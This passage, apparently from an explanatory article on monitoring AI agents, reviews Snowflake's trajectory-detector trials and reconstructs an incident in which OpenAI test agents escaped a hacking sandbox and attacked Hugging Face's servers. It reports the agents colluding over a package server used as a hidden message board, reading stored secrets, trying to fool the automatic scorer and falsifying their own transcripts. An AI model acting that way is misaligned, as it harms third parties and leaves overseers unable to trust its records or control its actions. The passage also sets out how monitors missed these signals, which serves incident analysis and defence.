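In a second post, Snowflake reports separate trials of a two-stage detector, in which a small model screens trajectories and a stronger one assesses those it flags. One trial covered about 6,000 sessions by staff who attack the company's systems to test them. The detector found risky activity by every one of them but raised no alerts once it took their authorization into account. This shows that context can suppress false alerts. Snowflake mentions no tester who misused this authorization, so the trial does not show that the detector would notice one.

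The other trial covered about 12,000 trajectories from engineers. The detector flagged three people. In the one genuine case, an agent had terminated a process for all users of a shared workspace. The other two people were doing development work that resembled a search for machines on a network.

Snowflake made a better attempt to find missed cases. Three language models independently reviewed every trajectory, including those the detector had judged harmless, and people examined the ones on which the models disagreed. But Snowflake does not report how many missed cases this review found, and people would never have examined a harmful case that all three models judged harmless.

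The company now processes about 18,000 trajectories a day and flags fewer than 0.2% of them. That is fewer than 36 a day, which analysts could review. If the precision were the same as in the 610 sessions, about one flag a day would be genuine.

### Warnings at OpenAI before the Hugging Face intrusion

Between July 11 and 13, 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where AI developers share models and datasets. Their task was ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises that they should have solved inside a sandbox. OpenAI describes the events in a technical report. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. According to Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content they accessed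 was five datasets that appeared to be related to the exercises.

OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but the agents used an internal server for software packages as an improvised message board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and that about 700 of those agents took part in the attack.

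OpenAI's report lists several earlier signals:

| Date | Signal | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw an agent use a message board, and saw forbidden internet access | None described |
| June 27 | A security tool reported a port scan inside the research network | Responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, but on-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required |
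| July 5 | An alert followed the failure of the package server | Responders found that someone had gained administrator access, and they rebuilt the server |
| July 19 | A security tool reported unusual use of accounts linked to the server | Staff began stopping the tests five and a half hours later |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. Better correlation can help only with the missed signs. On June 27, the tool and the responders had already connected a scan to a particular test, and the responders knew that the agents were using the server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The failure was the decision, two weeks before the intrusion, to let the test run.

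The events of July 5 also include a failure to correlate. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board, or did not understand its significance, although responders had found it eight days earlier. They treated the compromise mainly as a server weakness. They blocked the routes the agents had used, withdrew a shared credential and resumed the hacking tests on July 7. Agents were back on the internet at 00:06 UTC on July 8.

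The shared credential had also made the activity harder to trace. Many agents had used it, so nobody could tell from the account name in the server's log which agent had done what. The monitors for AI services described earlier had the opposite problem, because one attacker used many accounts.

Counting activity across the whole server would not have required telling the agents apart. Their activity was heavy enough to make the server unavailable on July 4. On July 20, one area of the rebuilt server's storage contained about 20 million files and folders. About 1.2 million of these were the agents' messages and files, and Wijk and colleagues estimate from a first inspection that less than 5% of the rest looked like ordinary use. An alert on unusual volume might therefore have detected the activity well before the outage, but nobody has published the server's normal volume, which would determine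 how often such an alert would be false.

### Two investigations of the same attack

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion independently. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model sorts the company's security signals, and correlating those signals revealed the attack. The company does not say which signals they were or when the first appeared. The agents first obtained data from its production systems early on Saturday, July 11, and Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13.

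Afterwards, it changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that signals took longer to reach someone that weekend, which would be a failure to respond rather than to correlate.

Hugging Face then used language models to reconstruct the attack from its logs. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked its requests, so it ran an open model on its own machines. The analysis recovered about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters, as quoted in Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit*. About 4,900 of these actions took place on July 9 and 10, before the agents had entered the production systems, according to daily totals in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

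Even with this large record, Hugging Face did not initially know who was responsible. When it announced the intrusion on July 16, it wrote that it did not know which model had powered the attack. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

On July 19, agents attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI says this activity did not contribute to the attack on Hugging Face, but the alert it triggered led OpenAI to discover its agents' connection to that attack. Between the alert and the first steps to stop the tests, agents read 956 stored secrets and gained control of an underlying server. OpenAI's staff then traced an earlier test to an outside account where agents had stored files. On July 20, they found Hugging Face credentials among those files and contacted the company.

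Three details matched. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because an attacker had taken them. Its investigators had also found the same outside account and the network name of OpenAI's package server. These matches let the two companies make the connection nine days after the agents first obtained production data and a week after the agents lost access.

Linking the investigations required only matching exact names and credentials. But each company had half of the evidence. Hugging Face could see the damage, while OpenAI had the agents' messages and reasoning. Neither company says when Hugging Face first noticed the name of OpenAI's server. If that was well before July 20, asking OpenAI about the name might have linked the investigations sooner.

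### What outside investigators checked

Nearly everything known about the alerts and the responses to them comes from the two companies. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings but does not identify those findings in its report. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three spent six days at OpenAI, but their agreement covered the agents' behavior and excluded the company's safeguards, its response and the accuracy of its report.

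Wijk and colleagues traced 100 random messages back to the agents that wrote them, and concluded that their roughly 1,300 transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the message board. They accepted no payment except free use of OpenAI's models, though OpenAI selected the data and could remove confidential details. Their findings about the number of agents, the messages and the agents' motives are therefore the main independently checked part of the account.

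The transcripts were so long that the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These assistants made mistakes that people did not notice for some time, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. A company that uses one model to monitor another could have the same problem.

Fortune (2026) wrote in July that the agents were looking for answers to the exercises and might not have considered this cheating. Wijk and colleagues corrected this explanation by reading the agents' reasoning. They found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, and that the agents recognized the attack as outside their task. Hugging Face's logs would have looked much the same under either explanation.

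The investigators also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, so that the record showed a different command from the one that had run. This matters because a monitor that reads trajectories needs a record that the agent cannot change. All the cases the investigators found were small tests. But OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate these records affected the logs its monitors see. The two accounts may concern different logs or runs, but neither report explains the difference.

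### Would a trajectory monitor have stopped the agents?

OpenAI says the monitor it now uses, which reads agents' reasoning and sequences of actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about their plans in their reasoning. But OpenAI made this judgment after it knew what to look for, it gives no false-positive rate, and nobody outside the company has checked the claim.

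OpenAI had kept the transcripts, apart from small gaps, so recording was not the main failure. Its earlier monitoring of agents' reasoning had focused on internal programming work, not research tests. On July 20, the day it linked its agents to the attack, OpenAI published its post about monitoring whole trajectories.

Some steps in the intrusion looked harmful on their own. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that another of its tools, which reviews tool calls that need extra permissions, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each agent run it examined. Monitoring single actions might have been enough to raise an alarm if OpenAI had used that tool in these tests. Correlation was more important for recognizing that hundreds of agents were working together and that two companies were investigating the same attack.

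OpenAI's most serious alerts now page staff at any hour, and staff who cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false are expected to pause the activity. This rule would probably have stopped the June 27 test. However, Snowflake's reviewers found 27 authorized sessions for every confirmed case, and 26 sessions remained unresolved after a detailed review. If OpenAI's alerts are similar, its staff will either pause a lot of legitimate research or come under pressure to dismiss alerts quickly.
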